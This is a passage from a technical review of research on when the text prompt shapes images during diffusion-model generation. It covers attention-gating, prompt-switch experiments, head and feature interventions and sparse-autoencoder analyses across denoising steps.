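Liu and colleagues compared images generated with the text present at every step, only up to step $m$, or only after step $m$. The table gives the FID (lower is better) for each condition on captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

| Model | $m$ and total steps | Text throughout | Text up to $m$ | Text after $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
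| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 10 of 25 | 23.9 | 23.0 | 37.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 of 25 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 53.3 |
| SDXL | 10 of 25 | 24.6 | 23.2 | 108.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 20 of 50 | 22.4 | 21.6 | 48.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 25 of 100 | 22.2 | 20.4 | 26.4 |

Removing the text after the first 40% of the steps slightly improved the score, while removing it from those first steps made the score much worse. Liu and colleagues therefore divide generation into a content-planning phase and an image-refining phase. The boundary can come quite early. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 20.9 with text at only the first five of 25 steps, and a worse 29.3 with text at only the first three.

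In the last row, the text was missing from only the first quarter of a 100-step run, and the score rose only from 22.2 to 26.4. The larger number of steps probably explains little of this, because with the percentage held at 40%, going from 15 steps to 50 lowered the score only from 58.6 to 48.4. By this measure, text in the first quarter is enough, and text in the other three quarters is nearly enough. This resembles the earlier two-step model, in which either step suffices, so the text is not necessary at the very beginning.

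However, FID reflects only overall statistics and might not detect that a red couch had turned blue, so it doesn't test when individual words affect the image.

The removal was also only approximate, because Liu and colleagues replaced the prompt with an empty one and the cross-attention layers still attended to its tokens. Switching to the empty prompt also stops classifier-free guidance, since the prompted and unprompted runs then receive the same input and the difference between them is zero. The small improvement in the "text up to $m$" column could come from ending guidance early, which other researchers had already found to help.

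T-GATE, the method that Liu and colleagues built on these findings, averages the cross-attention outputs of the prompted and unprompted runs at step $m$ and reuses that average at every later step. The prompt still directly affects those steps, but its effect no longer responds to the image. With $m = 10$, SDXL took 34.2 seconds per image instead of 53.2, and its FID improved from 24.6 to 23.4. On a benchmark of long prompts, its score for following the text fell from 74.9 to 72.4, so the later steps do make some use of newly computed cross-attention.

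Most of the saving comes from running the network once per step instead of twice, rather than from skipping cross-attention. For PixArt-Alpha, a transformer with cross-attention, a normal step takes 4.28 trillion multiply-add operations. Dropping the second run reduces this to 2.14 trillion, and skipping cross-attention as well reduces it to 1.83 trillion, so the dropped run accounts for about 87% of the saving per step.

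Self-attention, which passes information between image positions, mattered more in the late steps, unlike cross-attention. With T-GATE already storing cross-attention, PixArt-Alpha had an FID of 11.3. Reusing old self-attention outputs for several steps at a time worsened this to 11.8 in the early phase and to 19.2 in the late phase. Late steps seem to rely much more on what is already in the image, as we would expect if the prompt's earlier effect, carried in the image, has replaced its direct effect.

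Prompt-to-Prompt and T-GATE treat all cross-attention layers alike and mostly test the overall content and look of the picture. Later studies have found that the results depend on which layers, heads and details one examines.

### Lettering as an exception

The words on a sign are fine detail, so the theory predicts that they form later than the sign itself. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, looked for the layers that control this text. They generated an image from a prompt like "A sign that says" followed by a word. They changed one attention layer at a time, replacing the prompt's keys and values with those from a prompt containing a different word.

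Only three of SDXL's 70 attention layers controlled the lettering, and in Stable Diffusion 3 and DeepFloyd IF a single layer did. These layers responded only to the quoted word. When the researchers also changed the scene description in the substituted prompt, the scene in the image stayed the same.

They then delayed the substitution by a few steps and report that this improved the new lettering and better preserved the rest of the image. Their benchmark results are more mixed. The table gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the characters in the image match the new word, first with the substitution at every step and then with the delay.

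| Model | Steps skipped | Simple signs | Varied scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 4 of 50 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 of 50 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.47 → 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2 of 28 | 0.68 → 0.53 | 0.39 → 0.41 |

The scores for SDXL look low, but the model renders text poorly in any case. In another comparison, it scored 0.34 with the new word in all 70 layers. It scored 0.19 without any substitution, because different words share letters. In all six comparisons in the table, the delay also reduced the average difference in pixel values from the original image.

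In SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, the new word could still completely replace the old word used in the first few steps, judging by these scores. This rules out the claim that only the very first steps respond to text. In Stable Diffusion 3, however, a delay of just two steps made simple signs noticeably worse. These results don't contradict T-GATE, because all three delays end well before its usual boundary at 40% of the steps. Researchers would have to delay the substitution much further to find out when the lettering is settled.

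### Removing one word

Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, combine maps with an intervention on single words. They generate an image with Stable Diffusion, delete one word from the prompt, and generate again from the same seed. For every attention head, they calculate the distribution of contributions across tokens in each run, and the divergence between the two distributions is the head's "spike score". They use this score to identify the heads and modules that respond most to the missing word, and they report that heads specialise systematically across the denoising steps.

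Comparing two runs with the same seed, one with a word deleted from the prompt, is more informative than looking at a single map, because the deletion caused every difference between the runs. But a head may score high at a late step either because it responds directly to the missing word or because it responds to a latent that has been different since the first step. If "cat" is missing from the prompt, the late image has no cat, and heads that read from "whiskers" will behave differently even if they never read from "cat". Deleting a word also changes the encoder's vectors for the remaining words.

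A modified version could separate the two explanations. At each step, a researcher would run the network from the same latent with both the full prompt and the shortened one, which leaves only the direct effect. To show that a head matters for the final image, the researcher would also have to switch it off at the steps in question. Bau Lab's *Patch Explorer* is an interactive tool for such experiments that lets users choose a range of steps and alter the output of individual heads at chosen places in the image.

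### When the image rewrites the text

In joint attention, the text tokens also attend to the image tokens, so after the first block of a diffusion transformer, the vector at "cat" can contain information from the latent.

Qwen-Image, a large diffusion transformer, uses a vision-language model as its text encoder, which receives the prompt inside a chat template. Five tokens of the template, such as the marker that ends the user's turn, follow the prompt into the image model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found that on short prompts, these five tokens received 76% of all attention from image positions to text.

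The template tokens contain almost nothing about the prompt when they leave the encoder. When Li and colleagues replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts, the typical image hardly changed. Inside the image model, however, they come to represent the object. The researchers tested how this happens by blocking some of the attention while the model generated an apple. The apple remained when they blocked the template tokens' attention to the prompt's words, but disappeared when they blocked the tokens' attention to the image positions in at least the first two layers. They conclude that information about the word "apple" passes to the image positions in the first layer and from there to the template tokens in the second, and that later layers get it from the template tokens.

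The same study contains one of the clearest demonstrations that attention weight can be misleading. Li and colleagues ran the model on "An apple" and "A banana" and copied the queries, keys and values of individual heads from the banana run into the apple run. No banana appeared when they started with the heads that attend most to the prompt's words. When they started with the heads that attend least to those words, copying about 18% of the 1,440 heads was enough to produce one. They call the heads that attend most to the prompt "causally inert", which is a little too strong, because copying those heads first pulled the picture towards the generic portrait that the model generates for an empty prompt.

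These tests all took place within a single denoising step, so they show the order of events across layers but not across steps, where the evidence is weaker. Over a full generation, average attention fell from 0.009 to about 0.004 for a prompt token and from about 0.050 to 0.035 for a template token. The ratio of template to prompt attention therefore rose from 5.3 to 7.7, but this result again comes only from observing attention weights.

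In a pruning experiment, Li and colleagues removed the quarter of the heads that attend most to the prompt's words, but only during the last 80% of the steps. The GenEval score fell from 76.1 to 74.7, and a measure of human preference fell from 9.56 to 8.76. In a slightly smaller test with 288 heads, the GenEval score was 75.5 when the heads were selected this way and 51.3 when they were selected at random. After the first fifth of generation, the model can evidently draw the right objects without most of its direct attention to the prompt's words. The experiment doesn't show how much the same heads matter during the first fifth, when none were removed.

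This affects how to read the graphs that Mazur and colleagues built for FLUX.1 [schnell], which also uses joint attention. At a late step, a text-stream feature for "cat" may be active partly because the text tokens have attended to a latent with a cat in it. An edge from that feature then counts towards the text share, although some of what it transmits is a carried effect. The text share can therefore overstate the prompt's direct effect as well as understate it. FLUX.1 has no chat template, so its text tokens may behave differently from Qwen-Image's, but Li and colleagues found similar template tokens in its successor, FLUX.2. To measure the problem, one could stop the text tokens from attending to the image at a single step and recompute the graph.

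### Moving large activations between prompts

If the image positions take over information from the prompt so quickly, it should be possible to transfer content between two generations without changing the text. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) did this with "massive activations", the few channels (single coordinates of the activation vectors) whose average values are much larger than the rest. Across five diffusion transformers, setting these channels to zero severely damaged the images, while zeroing an equal number of weak channels had little effect.

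For the transfer, the researchers generated a source image and a target image from the same noise with different prompts, and copied the strongest channels from the source run into the target run. In FLUX.1 [schnell], copying them at all image positions in the middle layers essentially reproduced the source image, with a similarity of 98.0 to the source and 53.4 to the target. Copying them only at the positions of the source's main subject combined the two images, with a similarity of 71.2 to the source and 77.6 to the target.

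Also copying channels in the text stream added little. In all five models, the best setting for combining two prompts copied no text-stream channels. This agrees with another test by Li and colleagues, in which replacing only the text side of the apple run never produced a banana.

Turri and colleagues made every change at all denoising steps, so their results can't show when the prompt takes effect. The source run's activations at each step also reflect what its latent has accumulated so far, so copying them transfers the prompt's direct effect together with effects carried over from earlier steps. To separate these effects in time, one could copy the channels only during the first few steps in one experiment and only during the last few in another.

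## Changing or removing the prompt partway through generation

Changing the prompt during generation is a more direct way to find out when the prompt takes effect. The program starts with one prompt and switches to another after a chosen step. If "a red couch" becomes "a cat on a red couch" after ten of fifty steps and the finished picture contains a cat, then the prompt could still add a cat at that point. With a deterministic sampler and the same starting latent, every difference from the picture generated with "a red couch" throughout comes from the switch.

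Changing the prompt partway through generation is a causal experiment on the whole trajectory. The later steps all run normally, so the final image reflects how they respond to the change, even if they undo it. The experiment doesn't require access to the network's weights or activations. In the earlier notation, $V(S)$ is the amount of cat in the final image when the steps in the set $S$ receive the cat prompt. Adding the cat after $k$ of $N$ steps measures $V(\{k+1,\dots,N\})$, and dropping it after $k$ steps measures $V(\{1,\dots,k\})$. Because steps interact, these two experiments can place the same concept at different steps. Neither identifies the layers or features involved, although researchers also use prompt switches to test features found by other methods.

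### Early experiments

Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022), in *eDiff-I*, used prompt switches to argue that an image generator should have separate networks for different noise levels. Switching to a second prompt for the last 7% of the steps made no visible difference. Switching for the last 30% replaced a lemur and cards with a lion and honey, though the picture still showed the influence of the first prompt. Switching for the last 60% overrode the first prompt. Balaji and colleagues concluded that the network makes almost no use of the text late in generation. Their evidence is a single pair of prompts, judged by eye, and it supports this conclusion only for the very last steps, since the new prompt could still change the animal with 30% of the steps left.

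In *Conditional Image Generation with Pretrained Generative Model*, Shrestha and Xie (2023) had to switch prompts much earlier, within the first 20% of the steps, to get the second prompt's subject. In their method, CLIP compares each partly denoised image with the prompt, and the program adjusts the image to match it better. The network itself never receives any text.

Patashnik, Garibi and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, changed the prompt twice during generation. They gave Stable Diffusion a prompt for two balls on a street, replaced the balls with pyramids or mugs in the middle interval of denoising, and replaced those with something fluffy or metallic in the last. The finished picture had the layout of the balls, the shapes of the pyramids or mugs, and the texture of the fluffy or metallic object. They could therefore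 draw a basket in a new shape by using a related word in the middle interval and "basket" in the other two. However, they changed the noun only in the cross-attention values and kept the original prompt's keys throughout. The keys help determine where each word's content goes, so they may partly explain why the layout survived.

The best moment to switch depends heavily on the prompts. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a single switch to merge two subjects. When the two prompts would have produced very different pictures, an early switch nearly erased the first subject and a late one could leave out the second. *ATLAS* (2026) found a similar pattern when switching prompts in a non-diffusion model, which builds a picture at successively finer scales and never revises the coarser ones. A later switch left the picture closer to the original, and the switch stopped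 affecting colour, object identity, style and texture at different scales.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, tested the token that marks the end of a prompt. CLIP's encoder processes text from left to right, so this token's vector can summarise the whole prompt. Copies of the token fill any unused length. Yi and colleagues swapped the end tokens between 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair". The pictures mostly showed the object from the prompt that supplied the end tokens, although a colour from the other prompt sometimes survived. Using the swapped tokens for only the first few steps had almost the same effect. Changing a single word, such as "dog" to "cat", may therefore affect the picture largely through the end tokens.

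In another experiment, they removed the prompt for the last part of the run. They generated 30,000 images for each setting, using COCO captions. The table gives CLIP's score for how well the images matched their captions (higher is better). The DDIM runs took 50 steps, and the DPM-Solver runs, which used a faster sampler, took 25.

| Steps without the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDIM | Stable Diffusion 2.1, DDIM | PixArt-Alpha, DDIM | PixArt-Alpha, DPM-Solver |
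|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 31.4 | 28.2 | 30.7 |
| Last 20% | 31.0 | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| Last 40% | 30.9 | 31.4 | 25.7 | 30.7 |
| Last 60% | 30.5 | 31.1 | 19.6 | 29.4 |
| Last 80% | 28.2 | 29.7 | 15.0 | 20.6 |
| All | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 14.9 |

The Stable Diffusion models scored nearly as well when given the caption for only the first 40% of the steps as when given it throughout. With DDIM, PixArt-Alpha seems to depend on the caption for much longer, but most of this difference disappears with the other sampler, so the network alone can't explain it. As in the T-GATE experiments, removing the prompt also ended guidance. The scores don't show whether a different caption could still have changed the picture at that point.

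Guidance can also be turned off while the prompt stays in place. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) turned it off at both the start and the end of the run. On ImageNet, the largest EDM2 model achieved an FID of 1.40 with guidance at only 6 of its 32 steps, all at middle noise levels, compared with 1.81 when guidance acted throughout. Late guidance made little difference, but early guidance did harm by pushing the images for a prompt towards a few similar compositions. Exaggerating the prompt early therefore has a strong, though undesirable, effect, so the result doesn't show that the prompt matters only in the middle of the run.

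Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried turning guidance on or off at a single step. This consistently underestimated the harm from guidance, probably because it builds up over consecutive steps. Experiments that change the prompt at a single step could miss effects for the same reason.

### Prompt-conditioned intervention

These early studies showed a few examples or scored overall image quality. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, developed a systematic measurement for individual concepts, which they call prompt-conditioned intervention (PCI). It uses a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and a concept prompt that adds one thing, such as "a realistic photo of an old person". The program starts with the base prompt and switches to the concept prompt at a chosen point. A vision-language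 model then answers a yes-or-no question about the finished picture. Repeating this from many starting latents gives the insertion success:

$$C(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of pictures in which the judge finds the concept}}{\text{number of pictures with a switch at } \tau}$$

The time $\tau$ runs from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the clean image, so a larger $\tau$ means an earlier switch. Sammani and colleagues summarise each curve by the points where it reaches 50% and 70%:

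$$\tau_{50} = \min\{\tau : C(\tau) \ge 0.5\}, \qquad \tau_{70} = \min\{\tau : C(\tau) \ge 0.7\}$$

The 50% crossing is the latest point at which inserting the concept still works at least half the time. The distance between the crossings shows how abruptly the success rate falls with later insertion.

The method needs base pictures without the concept, which are hard to get when, for example, a model draws mountains in many of its landscapes. Sammani and colleagues used the judge to discard any starting latent (or "seed") that produced the concept under the base prompt, and added negative guidance to steer the base run away from the concept. Both measures probably make concepts seem to lock in earlier, because the remaining seeds are those that didn't favour the concept, and negative guidance pushes the latent further from it before the switch.

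### One curve from switch to verdict

Suppose we want to know how late in generation SDXL can add glasses to "a realistic photo of a person". SDXL takes 40 steps in this study, so $\tau$ falls by 0.025 per step. We first generate the picture with the base prompt and check that the person has no glasses. Then we return to the latent after 23 steps, where $\tau$ is 0.425, and run the remaining 17 steps with "a realistic photo of a person wearing glasses". We show the judge the finished picture, ask "Is the person in the image wearing glasses?", and count the answer as one success or failure.

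We repeat this for 100 seeds and every possible switch. The counts below are invented, but the crossings are close to SDXL's averages for accessories.

| Steps with the base prompt | $\tau$ at the switch | Pictures with glasses, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 96 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 90 |
| 18 | 0.550 | 72 |
| 19 | 0.525 | 68 |
| 23 | 0.425 | 52 |
| 24 | 0.400 | 47 |
| 40 | 0.000 | 0 |

The curve crosses 70% at 0.550 and 50% at 0.425, so the prompt can still add glasses about half the time after 23 of the 40 steps. With 100 seeds, a result of 52% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 62%. Near the 50% crossing, the curve changes by about four percentage points per step, so the crossing could be two or three steps off in either direction.

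Even when all the switches for one seed share the same base run, a full curve with 100 seeds takes as much computation as generating about 2,150 ordinary pictures. Sammani and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation and suggest testing fewer switch points.

### Which concepts lock in first

They applied the method to about 800 concept descriptions, most of which place a concept in a particular context, such as a river in a street. The five models were Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-Alpha and FLUX.1 [dev].

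Properties of the whole scene had to enter early. These included style, time of day, weather and season, and their curves also fell steeply. The colour of a table belonged to the same group, which fits the theory about spatial frequencies, because a large area of colour is a low-frequency pattern. Age and gender locked in around the middle of the run. Accessories were the latest of the human properties:

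| Model | 50% crossing for accessories | 70% crossing for accessories |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the 50% crossing for physical traits came much earlier, at 0.69. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 [dev], which both use rectified flow, generally locked in earlier than the other three models and had steeper curves.

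Context also affected when a concept locked in. SDXL could add a baby later to a playground than to a bus stop, but a teenager later to a bus stop than to a playground. Medical scrubs locked in earlier on a street than in a hospital, and a horse locked in earlier than a cat in a living room. Sammani and colleagues conclude that unusual combinations lock in earlier. The theory of critical windows could explain this, because larger differences settle at higher noise, earlier in generation, and a living room with a horse probably differs more from an ordinary living room than one with a cat does.

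Part of the effect could come from how reliably the model draws each combination. Suppose a horse appears in only 75% of the pictures even when the prompt names it from the start, while a cat always appears. Then 50% is two thirds of the horse curve's maximum but only half of the cat curve's, so the horse would seem to lock in earlier even if both curves had the same shape. Dividing each curve by its value at $\tau = 1$ would remove this effect, but the published crossings use the raw curves. Negative guidance is a less likely explanation, because common combinations probably need it more often and it should make them lock in earlier, not later.

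The other words in a prompt can also shift a curve. When Sammani and colleagues added two concepts at once, most pairs behaved almost as they did separately. But "female" and "sketch" could both be added later in generation when they appeared together than when they appeared separately. A concept's crossing time therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, so we can't assign "cat" or "red" a single number that applies to every prompt.

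### Using the curves to edit pictures

A later switch leaves more of the original picture intact, so the curves can also guide editing. Sammani and colleagues tested this with 88 pairs of prompts and 20 seeds per pair, or 1,760 edited images. They compared PCI with Stable Flow and with NTI+P2P, which extends Prompt-to-Prompt to existing photographs. All three scores were computed with CLIP, and higher is better for each.

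| Method | Similarity to the original | Match with the new prompt | Change in the requested direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI+P2P | 0.867 | 0.222 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.215 | 0.063 |
| PCI, switch at 30% success | 0.934 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| PCI, switch at 50% success | 0.889 | 0.224 | 0.139 |
| PCI, switch at 60% success | 0.863 | 0.229 | 0.153 |
| PCI, switch at 70% success | 0.835 | 0.234 | 0.168 |
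| PCI, switch at 90% success | 0.768 | 0.245 | 0.196 |

Sammani and colleagues recommend switching prompts between the 50% and 70% crossings. PCI beats both alternatives on every score at 50%, but at 60% and 70% it preserves less of the original than NTI+P2P does, contrary to their report that it wins on every score across this range. Earlier switches insert the concept more strongly but also change more of the rest of the picture, so an early word like "old" evidently affects much more than the face.

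### How the judge and the time axis affect the results

The judge, a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen-VL, answers only yes or no, so it can't distinguish faint glasses from obvious ones. Sammani and colleagues repeated the test for animals with three other vision-language models and got very similar curves. For abstract concepts such as "elegant", the smallest of the four models found the concept less often than the others. Rewording the prompts in five ways also didn't change the general shape of the curves.

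Agreement among models isn't the same as accuracy, since they may share mistakes. For comparison, Park, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation*, checked a larger Qwen judge against human labels for 100 videos and found agreement on 86%. Suppose PCI's judge were wrong 14% of the time, both when the concept is present and when it is absent. If the true success rate is $p$, the judge reports

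$$0.86\,p + 0.14\,(1-p)$$

The reported 50% crossing would still be correct, but the reported 70% crossing would correspond to a true success rate of 78%. If the judge sometimes missed concepts but never reported absent ones, a reported 50% would correspond to a true rate of 58%. Such errors could shift a crossing by a few steps. They probably don't explain why accessories come last, because a judge that missed small objects would make accessories seem to lock in earlier.

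The comparison between models is less certain, because it depends on what $\tau$ means. Sammani and colleagues give a formula in which $\tau$ is evenly spaced over the steps of every model, but they also kept the original samplers, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 doesn't normally space its noise levels evenly. In the version Mazur and colleagues studied, half the steps are done by the time the noise level $t$ reaches 0.75.

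The 50% crossing for accessories in SDXL is 0.41, where the noise is about 1.2 times as strong as the signal under the model's standard schedule. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 the crossing is 0.53. If that is a share of the steps, the noise there is a little over 3 times as strong as the signal. If it is the noise level $t$ itself, the ratio is only $0.53/0.47 \approx 1.1$. So accessories in Stable Diffusion 3.5 lock in either at much higher noise than in SDXL or at about the same noise, and the claim that rectified-flow models lock in earlier needs a comparison by noise level. Concepts within one model can be compared on either axis, because their order is the same on both.

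Results reported by noise level may also carry over better between runs with different numbers of steps. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues halved or doubled the number of steps in a smaller EDM2 model, the best interval for guidance stayed at the same noise levels.

### Why removing a concept fails sooner

Sammani and colleagues also reversed the switch, starting with the concept prompt and changing to the base prompt. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, removing a concept generally stopped working considerably earlier than adding one. They did not rely on these deletion curves because they found them less stable and harder to interpret. One reason they give is that the concept prompt has been pushing the latent towards the concept since the first step. Another is that some concepts replace each other, like night and morning, while others are simply present or absent, and the two kinds produce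 differently shaped curves.

There is a further asymmetry. The base prompt doesn't exclude the concept, since "a photo of a person" is a perfectly good description of an old person. Switching to it only stops promoting old age. The earlier example with two alternatives shows how much this can matter. Let the alternatives be a cat at $+10$ and a dog at $-10$, and suppose that the latent is typical for a cat at a noise strength of 7. The latent then favours the cat with log-odds of

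$$\frac{2 \times 10 \times 10}{7^2} \approx 4.1$$

Deleting "cat" at this step leaves a prompt that favours neither animal, so the log-odds of a cat stay at 4.1 and about 98% of the pictures still end up as cats. Replacing "cat" with "dog" gives a prompt that favours the dog by 99 to 1, which lowers the log-odds to $4.1 - 4.6 = -0.5$, and only 37% of the pictures end up as cats.

This also affects what counts as a committed image. Khilar restarted half-finished images with fresh noise and no prompt, which is like the neutral case. An image could pass that test and still change when given an opposing prompt.

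Deletion curves are useful for attribution despite these difficulties. If the image still contains a cat when "cat" is removed from the prompt after ten steps, the word's effect in those ten steps was enough, at least with the support of the remaining prompt. If adding "cat" after twenty steps can also produce a cat in the same model, then between steps ten and twenty the word can create a cat but isn't needed to keep one. Identifying this period requires both the deletion and insertion curves, and no single step within it determines whether the cat appears.

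### A committed image may still use the prompt

When a late insertion fails, the experiment shows only that the new prompt couldn't change the concept in the finished picture. The network may still respond to the new words at every remaining step, but too weakly to overcome what is already in the latent. The prompt may also affect details that the judge's question doesn't cover, such as the texture of the cat's fur.

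Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 [dev] both lock in early in the PCI experiments. Yet in the graphs by Mazur and colleagues, the text stream still carried 36% of the attribution in the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 at the lowest noise level tested, compared with 6% in FLUX.1 [dev]. This suggests that a network can keep using the prompt after it locks in.

The comparison is inexact because the text share only roughly measures the prompt's direct effect, and the two studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of the model. Even so, PCI's early crossings don't show that Stable Diffusion 3.5 ignores its prompt late in generation.

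A better test would combine a prompt switch with a measurement of its direct effect on the network's output. At each step, we would run the network on the same latent with each prompt, compare the outputs, and then continue both runs to the end. If the outputs differ clearly but neither finished picture contains the new prompt's concept, the network used the new prompt, but the image was already too fixed for the concept to appear.

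### Prompt switches in few-step video models

Park and colleagues made both kinds of measurement on video models. These models generate a video in short chunks, with four denoising steps for each, and a user can change the prompt between chunks. The network attends to a cache of earlier frames, which keeps the video continuous. Of 100 test switches, such as from a white teddy bear to a black one, 80% never took effect in the model Self Forcing and 64% never took effect in LongLive.

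To measure the direct effect, Park and colleagues fixed the noisy input at each step and ran the network with the old prompt and the new one. They then divided the size of the difference between the two clean estimates by the size of the previous chunk. With the cache hidden, this ratio averaged 0.62 for Self Forcing and 0.60 for LongLive at the first step, and 0.19 and 0.23 at the second. By the fourth step, it was 24 times smaller than at the first for Self Forcing and 13 times smaller for LongLive.

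With only four steps, this decline spans almost all of generation. It also covers only the direct effect, which later steps might have undone. However, when Park and colleagues added a correction towards the new prompt at just the first two steps, the average success rate across seven models rose from 21% to 58% for changes to a single attribute, so the effect of an early change often does last.

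The earlier frames were the main obstacle to switching prompts. Lateness doesn't explain most of the failures, because each new chunk received the new prompt from its first step. With the full cache visible, the sensitivity at the first step fell from 0.62 to 0.10 in Self Forcing and from 0.60 to 0.16 in LongLive. When Park and colleagues hid the cache while generating the first chunk after the switch, the share of successful switches rose from 20% to 75% in Self Forcing and from 36% to 78% in LongLive. The bear turned black, but it was a different bear, and the background changed too. In video, the old prompt can therefore persist through finished frames as well as through the latent, and an experiment that switches only the prompt can't separate their effects.

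## Tracking internal features from step to step

Researchers can look for the parts of the network that respond to a word, which a prompt switch doesn't identify, by following features through the run. For example, they can record when a "cat" feature first becomes active and how long it stays active. This method only works if the feature means the same thing at every step.

### Why a feature may not stay the same

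A layer's activations look quite different when the latent is mostly noise than when it is nearly clean. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) compared activations in the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 across a 50-step run. The activations from the first 10 to 15 steps formed one group. Those from the remaining steps formed another and differed from each other mainly in scale. Yamamoto and colleagues trained readers, language models that answer questions from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and found that a reader trained at one step also worked at nearby steps but was less accurate at distant ones.

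Drift in a feature's direction can make the feature seem to fade when it hasn't. Suppose the direction for fur turns by 60 degrees between the first step and the fortieth, but the network represents fur just as strongly at both. A dictionary trained on the first step would measure fur at half its actual strength at the fortieth, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5.

### Four kinds of dictionary

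Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each step, which avoids this error because each dictionary fits its own step. But features in different dictionaries don't correspond, so a researcher has to match them afterwards, for instance by comparing their labels.

A single dictionary trained on all the steps keeps each feature's identity the same throughout, but it has to fit activations with very different statistics. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) made this easier for PixArt-Alpha by scaling and shifting each activation according to the noise level, a method that Mazur and colleagues later used in their transcoders. The adjustment modestly lowered the reconstruction error on new images, from 0.0123 to 0.0102 averaged over 28 layers.

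Huang and colleagues also penalised differences between consecutive steps during training, which partly explains any smooth feature history in TIDE. They still saw feature activity change abruptly at the step where contours appeared.

Even with a shared dictionary, a concept can move from one feature to another. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one dictionary for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL, with a learned offset for each noise level. For each concept, they listed the five features that best distinguished prompts containing it from matched prompts without it. In an early block, the average overlap with the first step's list fell from 0.75 to 0.49 over the run, and the other three blocks showed the same trend. So "horse" has no single feature to follow from start to finish. Such short lists also vary with the random seed. When the prompts stayed the same and only the seeds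 changed, the top ten features for a concept overlapped by only 0.53.

For most concepts, the early block's share of the activity also fell during generation, while the later blocks' shares grew. Someone who looked only at the early block could wrongly conclude that the concept was fading from the whole network.

The fourth design, by Yeung and colleagues, takes the whole history of activations at one image position as a single input, so each feature describes a pattern across all the steps. The results from per-step dictionaries show why this might be useful.

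### Reading the layout from the first step

Tinaz and colleagues trained their SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the first, middle and last of 50 DDIM steps. At each of these steps, they trained separate dictionaries for three blocks and for the prompted and unprompted runs. Each dictionary has 5,120 features. With 20 features active at a time, the dictionaries for the middle block's prompted run explained 63% of the variance at the first step and 57% at the other two.

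To label the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and used existing vision models to outline the objects in them. A feature received an object's name if the region where it was active and the object's outlined region had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

They then used the labels to predict where each noun in 5,000 new prompts would appear. They marked an image position if the labels of its most active features were close in meaning to the noun. At the first step, the middle block's predictions had an average IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished image, equivalent to two regions of equal size sharing about 41% of their area. The clean-image estimate at that step shows nothing recognisable, so the activations contain information about the layout that isn't yet visible in the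 output. By the middle step, the accuracy had nearly levelled off.

Part of the score at the first step could come from the model's general tendencies, such as placing the main object near the centre. Predicting the layout from a run with the same prompt but different noise would show how large that part is.

The features also became more specific over time. At the last step, the region predicted for "church" left out the doors and windows, probably because they had their own features by then.

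### Moving objects and changing style

Tinaz and colleagues next altered the features and let generation continue. They divided the run into an early stage (the first 40%), a middle stage (the next 40%) and a final stage (the last 20%), and made all the changes in the network's middle block.

To move an object into one quarter of the picture, they added the directions of its features at positions inside that quarter and subtracted them everywhere else. They tried this with ten objects and all four quarters. To change the style, they added one feature's direction across the whole picture. They tested this on 1,000 prompts, using features for cartoons, paintings and beach scenes, and counted an edit as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the feature's labels. The last column gives the visible difference from the unedited image, measured as LPIPS, where 0 means no difference.

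| Stage | Object in the intended quarter | Successful style edits | Average rise in similarity | Visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

The chance success rate for the object test is 25%. The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates for style. Early edits moved the objects, but early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Middle-stage edits changed the style and left the objects in place. Final edits changed only fine texture.

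The early success with objects is good evidence that the layout could still change at that stage. The later failures are harder to interpret because the early edits used a strength setting of 4,000 and the middle ones only 400. Stronger edits might have moved more objects in the middle stage, although the weaker ones already distorted some pictures. In one case, the researchers tried to place the book where there was a teacup, and the teacup turned into a book.

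The success rate for style is lenient because it counts any rise in similarity, however small. The average rise is more informative, and it was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the other two.

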